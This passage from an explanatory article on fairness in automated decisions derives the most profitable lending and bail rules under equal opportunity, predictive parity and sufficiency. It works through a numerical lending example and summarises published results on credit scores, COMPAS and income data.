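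Lighthouse Reports could explain only part of this. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, while the city's ordinary process flagged about 7% of people, so the threshold was probably too low for live use. That would explain the excess flags, but not the reversal between groups. City staff also judged which flags were justified, so a change in their standards may have contributed. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, lists the model as out of use but still says it treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

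## Finding the best decision rule under equal opportunity

Suppose the bank has chosen equal opportunity and has calibrated scores for all its applicants. Many rules, such as approving everybody or drawing lots, would give both groups the same TPR, and the bank will want the one that costs it least.

### The bank's problem

For each applicant, the bank chooses d, the chance of approval, anywhere from 0 to 1. Approving someone with score p brings it αp + β(1 − p) on average, where α and β are, as before, its gains from approving a repayer and a defaulter (1 and −1 in the example). The bank's problem is to

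maximise the sum of d × [αp + β(1 − p)] over all applicants, subject to TPR in A = TPR in B

Without the constraint, the bank uses the cut-off given earlier, −β/(α − β), or 0.5 in the example.

The shape of the constrained answer is easy to see without any calculus. Once the bank fixes a group's TPR, it has fixed how many repayers it approves in that group, and so how much it earns from them. It can still choose how many defaulters it approves along with them, and each of those loses money. High scorers bring the fewest defaulters per repayer, so the bank should start at the top of the group's scores and work down until it has enough repayers. That is a lower-bound threshold. (If β were positive, even defaulters would be profitable. The bank would approve everybody, and TPR would be 1 in both groups.)

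### Putting a price on the gap

One way to find the two thresholds is to use a Lagrange multiplier, λ. The bank chooses the thresholds that maximise its profit minus λ times the amount by which A's TPR exceeds B's, with no other constraint. The right λ is the one at which these thresholds make the two TPRs equal.

Group A has 69 repayers, so approving an applicant there with score p raises A's TPR by p/69 on average. In B the figure is p/51. After the charge, approving someone with score p is worth

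in A: αp + β(1 − p) − λp/69

in B: αp + β(1 − p) + λp/51

The constraint therefore subtracts an amount proportional to the score in A, and adds one in B. Setting each line to zero gives the cut-offs:

A: −β / (α − β − λ/69)  B: −β / (α − β + λ/51)

An applicant with a score of 0 can't add to TPR, so approving them is worth β whatever λ is. As the score rises from 0, the value of approval follows a straight line. When β is negative the line starts below zero, so it can cross zero only once, on the way up, and everyone worth approving has a score above the crossing. A very large λ could make A's line slope downwards, but then the bank would approve nobody in A, not just the low scorers. (Predictive parity comes with no such guarantee, and can call for an upper-bound threshold.)

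Equal opportunity preserves within-group fairness because each group has one lower-bound threshold, so nobody loses a loan to someone in the same group with a lower score. When several people score exactly at the cut-off, the bank may have to approve some of them by lot. Such a lottery violates Baumann and colleagues' formal definition of within-group fairness, which requires everyone approved to have a strictly higher score than everyone refused in their group.

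The correction takes a different form under each criterion. If the bank had to equalise selection rates, every approval in A would carry the same penalty, so the cut-off would shift by a fixed amount. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) describes that correction as additive and the one for equal opportunity as multiplicative.

### The rule for the lending example

The single threshold of 0.5 gives a TPR of 0.913 in A and 0.706 in B. The bank can close this gap by lowering the TPR in A or raising it in B.

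To lower A's TPR, the bank should first refuse people scored 0.6, the least profitable group it now approves in A. Each refusal loses 0.2 in profit and removes an expected 0.6 repayers, so the bank loses a third of a unit of profit per repayer refused. A has 69 repayers, so at this rate the bank loses 23 in profit per unit of TPR.

To raise B's TPR, the bank has to lend to people scored 0.3. On average, each of these loans loses 0.4 and adds 0.3 repayers, so the bank loses 1.33 per additional repayer. Since B has 51 repayers, raising its TPR costs the bank 68 per unit of TPR. Lowering A's TPR costs much less, so the bank lowers it to 0.706.

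The bank then needs 48.7 approved repayers in A. The 50 applicants scored 0.9 supply 45 of them, and the bank gets the other 3.7 by approving about 6.2 of the 30 applicants scored 0.6. It doesn't change its decisions for B. Approvals in A fall from 80 to 56.2, and total profit falls from 68 to 63.2.

The table shows the most profitable rule at several other values of the common TPR.

| Common TPR | Approved in A | Approved in B | Profit on A | Profit on B | Total profit |
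|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.353 | 27.1 | 20 | 21.6 | 16 | 37.6 |
| 0.652 | 50 | 45.4 | 40 | 21.1 | 61.1 |
| 0.706 | 56.2 | 50 | 41.2 | 22 | 63.2 |
| 0.913 | 80 | 85.2 | 46 | 7.9 | 53.9 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 38 | 2 | 40 |

The multiplier confirms this, since λ = 23 gives a cut-off of 1/(2 − 23/69) = 0.6 for A and 1/(2 + 23/51), or about 0.41, for B. At A's cut-off, the profit on a loan equals the charge, so the bank is indifferent about how many applicants with a score of 0.6 it approves and can pick the number that makes the TPRs equal. Lowering B's cut-off from 0.5 to 0.41 changes no decisions because nobody in B has a score in between. With finer scores, the constraint would lead the bank to turn down some profitable applicants in A and make some loss-making loans in B.

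The best decision rule also depends on the relative sizes of the groups. If A had more than about three times as many applicants as B, with the same mix of scores, raising B's TPR would cost the bank less, so it would change its decisions in B instead.

If a regulator tolerated a small gap, the multiplier implies that the bank would save 0.23 per percentage point, so a tolerance of five points would raise profit to 64.4. Baumann and Heitz describe another kind of tolerance, a minimum ratio between the groups' rates. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths rule sets such a minimum for selection rates. Applied to TPR, a four-fifths rule would hardly affect this bank, since the ratio under the single threshold is already 0.77. Refusing 3.5 more people in A would satisfy the rule and reduce profit by 0.7.

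### The first results on credit scores

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced both the criterion and the method. The method starts from each group's ROC curve, which plots its TPR against its FPR as the threshold moves. Equal opportunity requires choosing points with the same TPR on every group's curve. If the curves are continuous, one fixed threshold per group is enough, without randomization.

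Hardt and colleagues tried this on 301,536 credit scores from 2003, divided into Asian, Black, Hispanic and white borrowers. A borrower counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. Lenders commonly required a score of 620 for a prime-rate loan, and borrowers with that score had an 18% chance of default. Hardt and colleagues therefore assumed a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers repay, which means a default costs it about 4.6 times what a repaid loan earns. They then calculated the most profitable rule under each of several constraints.

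| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable threshold for each race | 100% |
| Same threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Separation | 80.2% |
| Equal selection rates | 69.8% |

With the same threshold for everyone, Black borrowers who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. Equal opportunity removed that difference and cost the lender less than a quarter of what equal selection rates would have. Separation was expensive because the lender had to predict as badly for every group as it did for the group whose scores were least informative. The lender also had to choose randomly between two thresholds in each group.

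(The first two rows differ because the same credit score did not go with the same repayment rate for every race. A lender with calibrated scores would get the maximum profit from a single threshold.)

These percentages are not estimates of what equal opportunity would cost a real lender. An 18% chance of defaulting on at least one account corresponded to only about a 2% chance of defaulting on a given new loan. Hardt and colleagues used the broader measure because it made the difference between equal opportunity and separation easier to see.

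They also give a reason to welcome the cost. A lender that simply maximises profit may have little incentive to learn how to assess a small group, and the group's good borrowers suffer for it. Under equal opportunity, the lender bears the cost of its poor predictions and can reduce it by investing in better ones. The lending example only partly fits this account, because about 24 applicants in A lose their loans in addition to the bank's loss of 4.8.

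### Bail decisions in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues studied the same kind of problem for bail, with violent crime as the outcome and equal FPR as the constraint. If c is the disutility of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes prevented, then α is 1 − c, β is −c, and the unconstrained cut-off is c.

They proved that the best rule under equal FPR is again a threshold for each group, assuming that risk scores are spread continuously from 0 to 1. If a judge equalises FPR in any other way, then in at least one group the judge detains some people while releasing others with higher risk. The judge could instead release some of the lower-risk detainees and detain higher-risk people in their place, keeping FPR the same. Lower-risk people are more likely to be harmless, so releasing one of them allows the judge to detain more than one higher-risk person. The judge would then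 detain more people who would have committed a violent crime, and the same number of harmless people.

To measure the tradeoff in practice, they used data on 3,377 defendants from ProPublica's Broward County dataset and trained their own risk model without race. Every rule had to detain 30% of defendants, about the share that COMPAS rated medium or high risk. A single threshold detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

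When the false positive rates were equalised, estimated violent crime by released defendants rose by 7%, and 14% of the people detained would have been released under the single threshold. When detention rates were equalised instead, these figures were 9% and 17%.

The apparent loss from equalising FPR depends on what one measures. In Baumann and Heitz's bail test, described earlier, it lowered the share of correct decisions by only 0.6 percentage points. They counted any reoffending, weighted both kinds of mistake equally, and didn't fix the number of people detained. An analyst who thinks a violent crime is far worse than a needless detention will care more about the 7% figure. That figure is based on recorded arrests, though Corbett-Davies and colleagues think uneven policing distorts arrests for violent crime less than arrests for minor offences.

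### Explicit formulas and tolerated gaps

Corbett-Davies and colleagues showed that the best rule has a threshold for each group, but they gave no formula for it. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) provides one for any tolerated gap in TPR, and extends the method to unequal costs of mistakes and to separation. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban derive the formula from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result about which statistical test makes the most true detections within a limit on false alarms. The bank's problem has the same structure, because it wants as much profit as possible within a limit on the gap.

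In the lending example their formula gives the same cut-offs, 0.6 and 0.41. (Their multiplier is 0.115, which is 23 divided by the 200 applicants, because they work with shares of the population instead of head counts.)

Zeng and colleagues also prove that the number of mistakes is a convex function of the tolerated gap, so closing each further point of the gap adds at least as many mistakes as closing the one before. In the example, each point adds 23 mistakes, because everyone the bank newly refuses has a score of 0.6. A lender with finer scores would start by refusing applicants just above 0.5, on whom it barely makes a profit, and each point would add more mistakes as it moved on to higher scores. Such a lender could remove much of the gap with few extra mistakes, which is a practical argument for tolerating a small gap.

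### From the formula to a working rule

To apply this, a bank first estimates scores and checks that they are calibrated in each group. If its records cover only past borrowers, the scores of people it would have refused depend on the assumptions about missing outcomes discussed earlier, and so do the TPRs it calculates from those scores.

It then calculates each group's TPR at successively lower cut-offs. If the scores are calibrated, this doesn't require outcome data, because TPR is the sum of the scores above the cut-off divided by the sum of all the scores in the group. In A, the scores of the applicants at 0.9 add up to 45, and all the scores add up to 69, so a cut-off just above 0.6 gives a TPR of 0.652. A cut-off just above 0.3 gives 0.913.

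The bank then searches for the best common TPR. Hardt and colleagues show that the cost is a convex function of the common TPR, so profit rises to a single peak and then falls, as in the table above. The bank can compare profit at two values, discard the part of the range beyond the worse one, and repeat. Alternatively, it can search over λ. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) derives the range to search, which in the example runs from 0 to 69, where A's cut-off reaches 1. Halfway, at 34.5, A's cut-off is 0.67 and its TPR is 0.652, which is below B's, so λ is too high. At 17.25, A's cut-off is 0.57 and its TPR is back at 0.913, so λ is too low. Repeated halving converges on 23, where the bank needs its lottery.

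Finally, the bank should test the rule on data that it didn't use to set the thresholds. Sharma and colleagues set thresholds on one sample and measured mistakes and unfairness on another. Corbett-Davies and colleagues used 70% of the data to fit the model and thresholds and 30% to test them, and averaged the results over 100 such splits.

Small samples are a serious problem because they make the measured TPRs noisy. Suppose the true TPR is 0.706 in both groups, and the test data contain 69 repayers from A and 51 from B. The measured TPRs would differ by at least ten percentage points about a quarter of the time. With a hundred times as many applicants, even a two-point gap would be rare. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, warn that estimated thresholds can be very sensitive to noise, and that with little data it may seem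 that no rule satisfies the constraints. They first choose a target TPR and FPR that each group's scores can achieve, then mix thresholds at random to hit those targets. On COMPAS data and a US income dataset, this method came close to satisfying equal selection rates, separation and predictive parity together.

Adjusting thresholds lets the bank respond to a stricter rule without retraining its model, but it can't make up for a poor model. Hardt and colleagues' guarantee that thresholds are enough applies when the score is the true probability of repayment given everything the bank knows about the applicant. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, cite a 2017 analysis by Woodworth and others, which found that adjusting a trained model to satisfy separation can miss the most accurate rule. Sakata and Fukuchi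 instead train the model for later adjustment, so that its internal representation places people close to the decision boundary of the fairest rule. They show that relaxing the fairness requirement then recovers more accuracy. They developed the method for equal selection rates, so it may not carry over unchanged to equal TPRs.

### Using group membership to decide

To apply two thresholds, the bank has to know each applicant's group when it decides, and treat applicants differently because of it. In the example, an applicant with a score of 0.6 is certain to get a loan in group B but has only a 21% chance in group A.

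Setting a different threshold for each group may be unlawful. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that with race-specific thresholds for bail, a judge could release a Black defendant and detain an equally risky white one. They think US courts would probably apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding standard of review under the Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause, and they count this in favour of a single threshold. That clause binds public bodies, so a private lender would have to look to the discrimination statutes that cover credit. Whether separate thresholds are lawful may also differ between countries.

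Zeng and colleagues derive the best rule for a decision maker who can use group membership to design the rule but not to apply it. The charge or bonus then depends on the probability, given the applicant's other characteristics, that they belong to A or B. An applicant from A who lives in a district where most people are from B would get some of B's bonus. This rule doesn't use the applicant's group explicitly, but it no longer guarantees within-group fairness. The bank might refuse one applicant from A and accept another with a lower score because the second applicant's other characteristics are less typical of A.

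Courts can also reduce the harm from unequal error rates while keeping a single threshold. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest collecting better data to reduce mistakes, or raising the detention threshold for everyone. Courts could also make mistakes less harmful, for example by supervising risky defendants in the community instead of jailing them. None of these changes would make the error rates equal, but each could reduce the number of harmless people in jail.

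## Finding the best decision rule under predictive parity

Suppose the bank chooses predictive parity instead. PPV is harder to work with than TPR because its denominator, the number of people approved, changes with every decision. Baumann and colleagues solve this in two steps. They first fix one value of PPV, v, for both groups and find the best rule for each group separately. They then repeat this for every possible v and choose the v that gives the highest total profit.

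### The best rule for a fixed PPV

When PPV is v, a loan brings the bank αv + β(1 − v) on average, or 2v − 1 in the example. Total profit is this amount times the number of loans, whoever gets them. So if v is high enough for lending to pay, the bank wants to approve as many people as it can at that PPV. (If v is too low, the bank wants to approve as few as possible. That means one person per group, since a group with no approvals has no PPV.)

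A bank that can make only a limited number of loans therefore has no reason to care how it divides them between the groups. Suppose it has money for 60. Its profit is highest, at 48, if it lends only to people scored 0.9, which gives a PPV of 0.9 in both groups. It could approve 50 people in A and 10 in B, or 40 in A and 20 in B. Profit and PPV are the same either way, but B's TPR is 0.18 in the first case and 0.35 in the second.

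With no such limit, the bank has to work out how many approvals an average score of v allows. In group B with v = 0.7875, each of the 20 applicants who score 0.9 is 0.1125 above v, which gives a total surplus of 2.25. An applicant who scores 0.6 is 0.1875 below v, so the surplus can offset 12 of them, but fewer than five applicants who score 0.3. The bank therefore gets the most approvals by starting with the highest scorers and working down until the average falls to v.

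This works because v is above B's base rate. If v is below a group's base rate, approving everyone gives an average that is too high, and now the high scorers use up the room. The bank gets the most approvals by starting with the lowest scorers and working up until the average rises to v. Baumann and colleagues' theorem states both cases:

- If v is above a group's base rate, the best rule for that group is a lower-bound threshold.
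- If v is below a group's base rate, the best rule is an upper-bound threshold, and the bank refuses the people most likely to repay.

(If v equals the base rate, the bank approves everyone.)

The average score of the n highest scorers falls as n grows, and reaches the base rate when n includes the whole group. Once this average has fallen to v, no larger selection can average v, because even the highest scorers would average less. Similarly, the average of the n lowest scorers rises towards the base rate as n grows, and once it reaches v, any larger selection averages more than v. Baumann and colleagues assume large groups with people at every score from 0 to 1. With only three scores, the bank also needs a lottery at the cut-off, as it did under equal opportunity.

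### The predictive-parity rule for the lending example

The bank can now search over v. Each row of the table gives the most profitable rule at that PPV.

| Common PPV | Approved in A | Approved in B | Profit on A | Profit on B | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 87.5 | 58.3 | 28.0 | 18.7 | 46.7 |
| 0.69 | 100 | 53.8 | 38.0 | 20.5 | 58.5 |
| 0.72 | 92.9 | 50 | 40.9 | 22.0 | 62.9 |
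| 0.75 | 86.7 | 40 | 43.3 | 20.0 | 63.3 |
| 0.7875 | 80 | 32 | 46.0 | 18.4 | 64.4 |
| 0.80 | 75 | 30 | 45.0 | 18.0 | 63.0 |
| 0.90 | 50 | 20 | 40.0 | 16.0 | 56.0 |

The best common PPV is 0.7875, which A already has under the single threshold, so the bank changes nothing in A. In B it still approves all 20 applicants scored 0.9 but refuses 18 of the 30 scored 0.6. Each refusal costs it 0.2, so profit falls from 68 to 64.4. B's approvals fall from 50 to 32 and its TPR from 0.706 to 0.494, while A's TPR stays at 0.913.

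Under equal opportunity, the bank instead cuts approvals in A and leaves those in B unchanged. Predictive parity costs the bank 3.6 and equal opportunity costs it 4.8, so a bank free to choose between them would prefer predictive parity, under which it refuses more people in B.

(This is also the rule whose unequal treatment the outcome test failed to detect earlier.)

The bank could instead have lowered A's PPV to 0.72 by lending to about 13 of the people in A with a score of 0.3, at a cost of 5.1. If B had more than about 1.43 times as many applicants as A, with the same mix of scores, refusing people in B would cost more than 5.1, and the bank would lower A's PPV instead. It would switch directly from one plan to the other, with no compromise in between.

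Allowing a small gap can also change which group the bank adjusts. If a regulator tolerated a gap of five percentage points, the most profitable plan would be to make three more loans in A to people scored 0.3 and keep all 50 approvals in B, for a profit of 66.8. Under predictive parity, closing a further point of the gap can cost less than closing the one before, whereas under equal opportunity it costs at least as much. This is because refusing someone scored 0.6 barely raises B's average score when that average is 0.72, but each refusal raises it by more as the average climbs and the number of borrowers shrinks. So a bank that prepares for a strict rule by first meeting a lenient one may have to reverse its changes.

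### How a low score becomes an advantage

Lagrange multipliers explain why predictive parity can produce an upper-bound threshold and equal opportunity can't. The approved applicants in a group have an average score of v when their values of p − v add up to zero. If the group's multiplier is μ, approving someone with score p is worth

αp + β(1 − p) + μ(p − v)

Under equal opportunity, the extra term was proportional to p, so approving someone with a score of 0 was always a loss. Under predictive parity, the extra term is proportional to p − v. When μ is negative, this term raises the value of approving anyone who scores below v and lowers the value of approving anyone who scores above it. The value of an approval rises with the score at a rate of α − β + μ, so if μ is below −(α − β), approving a low scorer is worth more to the bank than approving a high scorer.

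Under the best rule for the lending example, μ is about 1.07 in B and −0.43 in A. Since α − β is 2, the value of an approval still rises with the score in both groups. In B, approving someone scored 0.6 has a value of exactly 0, so the bank can choose among those applicants at random.

The same scores lead to an upper-bound threshold if the bank gains 3 on a repaid loan and still loses 1 on a default, and if B has 2,000 applicants while A still has 100. The bank then breaks even at a score of 0.25 and would like to approve everybody, which would give a PPV of 0.69 in A and 0.51 in B. To raise B's PPV to 0.69, the bank would have to refuse 923 people there and lose about 185 in profit, whereas lowering A's PPV to 0.51 would lose it only 120.

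To keep A's PPV down to B's level, the bank approves all 20 people in A scored 0.3, all 30 scored 0.6, and about 4 of the 50 scored 0.9. The multiplier for A is −6.67, so an approval there is worth 1.6 to the bank at a score of 0.3, 0.8 at 0.6, and nothing at 0.9. Approving people with higher scores is worth less, even though they repay more often, because it raises A's PPV.

The bank also has to check the whole range of v, because total profit can have more than one peak. In this case, total profit is 2,136 at a PPV of 0.51, falls to about 2,053 at 0.63, and rises to a second peak of 2,071 at 0.69. The search described for equal opportunity works reliably only when there is one peak, so here it could settle on the lower one.

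### Three synthetic populations

Baumann and colleagues found the same behaviour with continuous scores. Their bank gains 7 on a repaid loan and loses 3 on a default, so it breaks even at 0.3. Each population has two groups, and group 0 always has the lower base rate. Baumann and colleagues report these results:

| Population and group | Applicants | Base rate | PPV with one cut-off at 0.3 | Scores approved under predictive parity | Common PPV |
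|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, group 0 | 20,000 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.27 to 1 | 0.64 |
| 1, group 1 | 20,000 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.33 to 1 | 0.64 |
| 2, group 0 | 20,000 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.44 to 1 | 0.60 |
| 2, group 1 | 20,000 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.08 to 1 | 0.60 |
| 3, group 0 | 20,000 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.37 to 1 | 0.56 |
| 3, group 1 | 2,000 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0 to 0.84 | 0.56 |

In the first population, the group with the lower base rate has the higher PPV under a single cut-off, and predictive parity lowers its cut-off slightly. In the second, that group has the lower PPV, so predictive parity raises its cut-off from 0.3 to 0.44. On the distribution that Baumann and colleagues used, this cuts its selection rate from about 65% to 41%, while almost everyone in group 1 gets a loan. They expect the second pattern to be common in practice, because when two groups' scores have similar shapes, the group with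 the lower base rate usually has the lower PPV. The lending example also follows this pattern.

The third population differs from the second only in the size of group 1. Refusing people in group 0 now costs the bank far more than distorting its decisions in group 1, so it chooses a PPV of 0.56, which is below group 1's base rate. To get a PPV that low in group 1, it lends only to people with scores from 0 to 0.84. It refuses the top-scoring 12% or so of the group because lending to them would raise the PPV, and it lends to the 8% who score below 0.3, even though it expects to lose money on them.

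A bank would probably struggle to defend this rule to the applicants it refused. A regulator could ban upper-bound thresholds at little cost to the bank. Under such a ban, the best plan for the third population is to approve everyone in group 1 and raise group 0's cut-off to 0.44, which would reduce profit by only about another 3% on these distributions. Most of the burden would move to group 0. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work, says that when a constraint meant to improve fairness makes some subgroups significantly worse off, this raises questions about whether the constraint is appropriate.

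### When the positive decision is detention

Baumann and colleagues also applied their method to ProPublica's COMPAS data. They trained a logistic regression model to predict reoffending, and 69% of its predictions were correct. Here D=1 means detention, so a lower cut-off is worse for defendants. The researchers compared three judges who weigh mistakes differently. In each pair of figures below, the first is for Caucasian defendants (base rate 0.40) and the second is for non-Caucasian defendants (base rate 0.49).

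| How the judge weighs mistakes | Single best cut-off | PPV at that cut-off | Cut-offs under predictive parity | Common PPV | FOR under predictive parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equally | 0.50 | 0.65, 0.68 | 0.52, 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.30, 0.33 |
| Needless detention ten times as bad | 0.85 | 0.92, 0.92 | 0.84, 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.38, 0.46 |
| Releasing a reoffender ten times as bad | 0.15 | 0.42, 0.50 | 0.27, 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.18, 0.03 |

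The first two judges hardly have to change anything. Without a constraint, the third detains everyone with a risk above 15%. Under predictive parity, this judge detains Caucasian defendants only if their risk is above 27%, but detains non-Caucasian defendants if it is above 5%, which means detaining nearly all non-Caucasian defendants. Among those released, 18% of Caucasian defendants reoffend, compared with 3% of non-Caucasian defendants. So a non-Caucasian defendant must have a much lower risk than a Caucasian defendant to be released, although the constraint was supposed to make the decisions fairer.

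The reason is the same as in lending. At a cut-off of 0.15, detained non-Caucasian defendants reoffend more often than detained Caucasian defendants. The judge can reduce that gap by detaining fewer low-risk Caucasian defendants or more low-risk non-Caucasian ones, and does some of each. Baumann and colleagues add that if the non-Caucasian group were much smaller, the best rule for that group would be an upper-bound threshold, so the judge would release its highest-risk members.

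The table is also relevant to Northpointe's defence of COMPAS. The same model has equal PPVs at the second judge's cut-off but unequal PPVs at the third judge's. Baumann and colleagues conclude that passing a test of PPV or FOR doesn't make a prediction model fair in general, because the test's result depends on the costs that set the cut-off.

### A check to run first

Zeng and colleagues (2022) give a simple check that a bank can use to learn in advance whether predictive parity could force it to turn away its best applicants. The bank calculates each group's PPV at the cut-off it would use with no constraint. If the lowest of these PPVs is at least as high as the highest base rate, every best rule under predictive parity consists of lower-bound thresholds.

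This follows from the theorem above. Each group's profit is highest at its PPV under the unconstrained cut-off and falls as v moves away from that PPV in either direction. The bank therefore has no reason to choose a v below the lowest of these PPVs. If the lowest PPV is at least as high as every base rate, then v is too, and the bank does not need an upper-bound threshold for any group.

The lending example passes the check because its lowest PPV, 0.72 in B, is above its highest base rate, 0.69 in A. It would still pass if B were a thousand times larger than A. The second synthetic population fails, with a PPV of 0.51 and a base rate of 0.60, and so do the third judge's decisions, with a PPV of 0.42 and a base rate of 0.49. In both cases, the best rule still has two lower-bound thresholds. So passing the check is sufficient but not necessary to rule out upper-bound thresholds.

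The check can be skipped if no group's base rate is above the cut-off. Everyone selected has a score at least as high as the cut-off, so PPV is at least that high too, and the check is bound to succeed. Zeng and colleagues expect base rates to be no higher than the cut-off where false positives are very costly, as in much lending, or where few people qualify, as in selective hiring. A bank like the one in Hertweck and colleagues' example, which needs a repayment probability of 0.91 to break even, would pass easily. The check is most likely to fail when the decision maker is willing to say yes to almost everyone.

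Zeng and colleagues prove a partial converse. Under a technical condition on the scores, if a population fails the check and the group with the low PPV makes up a large enough share of it, then no best rule consists of lower-bound thresholds. The share their result requires can be larger than necessary. For the distributions in Baumann and colleagues' third population, it would require group 0 to be more than 99% of all applicants, but the best rule already uses an upper-bound threshold when group 0 is 91%.

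### From the check to an algorithm

Zeng and colleagues build the check into an algorithm called FairBayes-DPP, which works for any number of groups. It first trains a model to estimate everyone's score, with no fairness constraint, and then runs the check on the data. If the check fails, the researchers recommend using a different fairness criterion. If it succeeds, the algorithm tries a grid of cut-offs for one group. For each, it finds the cut-offs that give the other groups the same PPV, which is quick because PPV never falls as a cut-off rises. Finally, it picks the combination with the lowest total loss from mistakes.

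Zeng and colleagues tested their algorithm on synthetic data, measuring the gap by adding up how far each group's PPV was from the overall PPV. When the groups had base rates of 0.2 and 0.6, the algorithm reduced the gap from 0.113 to 0.038 on average, while accuracy fell from 78.1% to 77.8%. When both groups had a base rate of 0.2, the gap was 0.049 with the algorithm and 0.046 without it. The best rule in that case has no gap, and the measured gap was sampling noise, even with 5,000 people in each test set.

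The algorithm also reduced the gap on COMPAS and US income data with almost no loss of accuracy. Zeng and colleagues then tried it on more than 200,000 photographs of faces, predicting 27 labelled attributes with women and men as the groups. Only the attribute "Young" failed the check.

FairBayes-DPP uses fixed cut-offs without lotteries, which works well when scores are nearly continuous but would work badly for the bank with three scores. Fixed cut-offs can give A a PPV of 0.9, 0.7875 or 0.69, and B a PPV of 0.9, 0.72 or 0.51. The two groups' PPVs can match only at 0.9, where the bank earns 56 instead of the 64.4 it could earn with a lottery.

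### Requiring equal FOR as well

Sufficiency adds the requirement that refused applicants would repay at the same rate in both groups. (Equal FOR on its own has a mirror-image solution. The decision maker fixes a FOR and, where refusals at that rate are worthwhile, refuses as many people as possible. The results can be just as strange. For the judge who minds needless detention most, equal FOR means detaining Caucasian defendants only above a risk of 0.98 and non-Caucasian defendants above 0.62.)

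Once PPV is fixed at v, a group's FOR depends only on how many of its members the bank approves. If n of the group's N applicants get loans,

FOR = (base rate × N − v × n) / (N − n)

Under the best predictive-parity rule, the FOR is 6/20 = 0.30 in A and 25.8/68 = 0.38 in B. The bank can't lower B's FOR without changing PPV, because it already approves as many people in B as that PPV allows. So it has to raise A's FOR to match, by approving about 76 people in A while keeping their average score at 0.7875.

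No threshold does that, since the threshold for this PPV approves 80. The bank could instead use a lottery to give each of those 80 people a 95% chance of a loan. Two or three applicants with scores of 0.9 would then be denied loans, while most of those with scores of 0.6 would get them. Baumann and colleagues prove that the best rule under sufficiency violates within-group fairness in this way in every group but one, unless the groups' thresholds happen to produce the same PPV and FOR.

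The lending example is one of those exceptions, but only because the bank's scores are so coarse. At a PPV of 0.72, the bank keeps its approvals in B unchanged and approves about 13 more applicants in A, all with a score of 0.3. Everyone it refuses in either group then has a score of 0.3, so both FORs are 0.30. This rule is the best under sufficiency and earns a profit of 62.9.

### An exact method for a limited set of scores

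Many real scores take only a few values, like the ten COMPAS ratings, so the assumption of continuous scores doesn't hold. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, solve the problem exactly for any finite set of calibrated scores. (Their name for sufficiency is "predictive parity".)

The first step is to map every pair of PPV and FOR that a single group can reach. The base rate equals the selection rate times PPV plus the refusal rate times FOR, so at a given selection rate, raising PPV lowers FOR along a straight line. The threshold rule is at one end of the line, with the highest possible PPV and the lowest possible FOR. A lottery that ignores the scores is at the other end, where both rates equal the base rate. The bank can reach any point between them by using the threshold for a random subset of applicants and the lottery for the rest. When it approves 80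 people in A, the threshold gives a PPV of 0.79 and a FOR of 0.30, the lottery gives 0.69 for both, and an even mixture gives 0.74 and 0.495.

The lines for all selection rates make up the group's feasible region. Sufficiency requires a pair that lies in both groups' regions, and Benger and Ligett prove that the most accurate such pair is on the edge of the overlap. Usually that point is on the edge of one group's region and inside the other's. The first group can then use a threshold, perhaps with a lottery at the cut-off, but the second needs a rule that sometimes selects someone with a lower score over someone with a higher one. The algorithm follows the edge of the overlap piece by piece and finds the best point on each piece by solving a quadratic equation. Its only inputs are the scores, how common each score is in each group, and people's group membership.

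Benger and Ligett tested the method on three datasets, counting both kinds of mistake equally. In each pair of figures, the first is for white people and the second is for Black people, except in the income data, where the first is for men and the second is for women.

| Data and predicted outcome | PPV before | FOR before | Common PPV and FOR after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
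| FICO credit scores, no default | 0.91, 0.79 | 0.20, 0.13 | 0.91 and 0.23 | 0.8819, 0.8676 |
| COMPAS ratings, reoffending | 0.66, 0.68 | 0.33, 0.36 | 0.64 and 0.33 | 0.6629, 0.6563 |
| ACS Income (California), above $50,000 | 0.80, 0.76 | 0.17, 0.14 | 0.78 and 0.15 | 0.8190, 0.8167 |

The losses in accuracy are small, at most 1.4 percentage points. The other columns give some indication of who is made worse off. In the credit data, PPV and FOR both rise in both groups, though PPV rises only slightly for white borrowers. With base rates fixed, that can happen only if the lender approves fewer people in each group. In the COMPAS data, both rates fall for Black defendants, so the rule must predict reoffending for more of them. It predicts reoffending for every Black defendant rated 5 or above, while the nearest threshold for white defendants is 6.

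Benger and Ligett's COMPAS result also depends on scoring each rating by the reoffending rate of everyone who received it and assuming that this rate is correct for both racial groups. In the income data they had to estimate their own scores, so the two criteria held only approximately on new data. The average gap between men and women fell from 3.6 to 0.5 percentage points for PPV and from 3.3 to 0.4 for FOR. Benger and Ligett prove that if no score is wrong by more than some amount in either group, neither gap can exceed twice that amount.

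A decision maker can also look for the rule that comes closest to separation among those that satisfy sufficiency. This rule had an accuracy of 0.8659 on the credit data and 0.6526 on COMPAS, both close to the best possible under sufficiency.

Exact sufficiency is harder to achieve with more groups, because all the feasible regions have to overlap. If they don't, only degenerate rules satisfy it. For example, the bank could approve everybody in A and nobody in B. Each decision would then apply to only one group, with no other group to compare it to. As Benger and Ligett point out, this satisfies the formal definition of sufficiency.

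## Checking who gains and who loses under each rule

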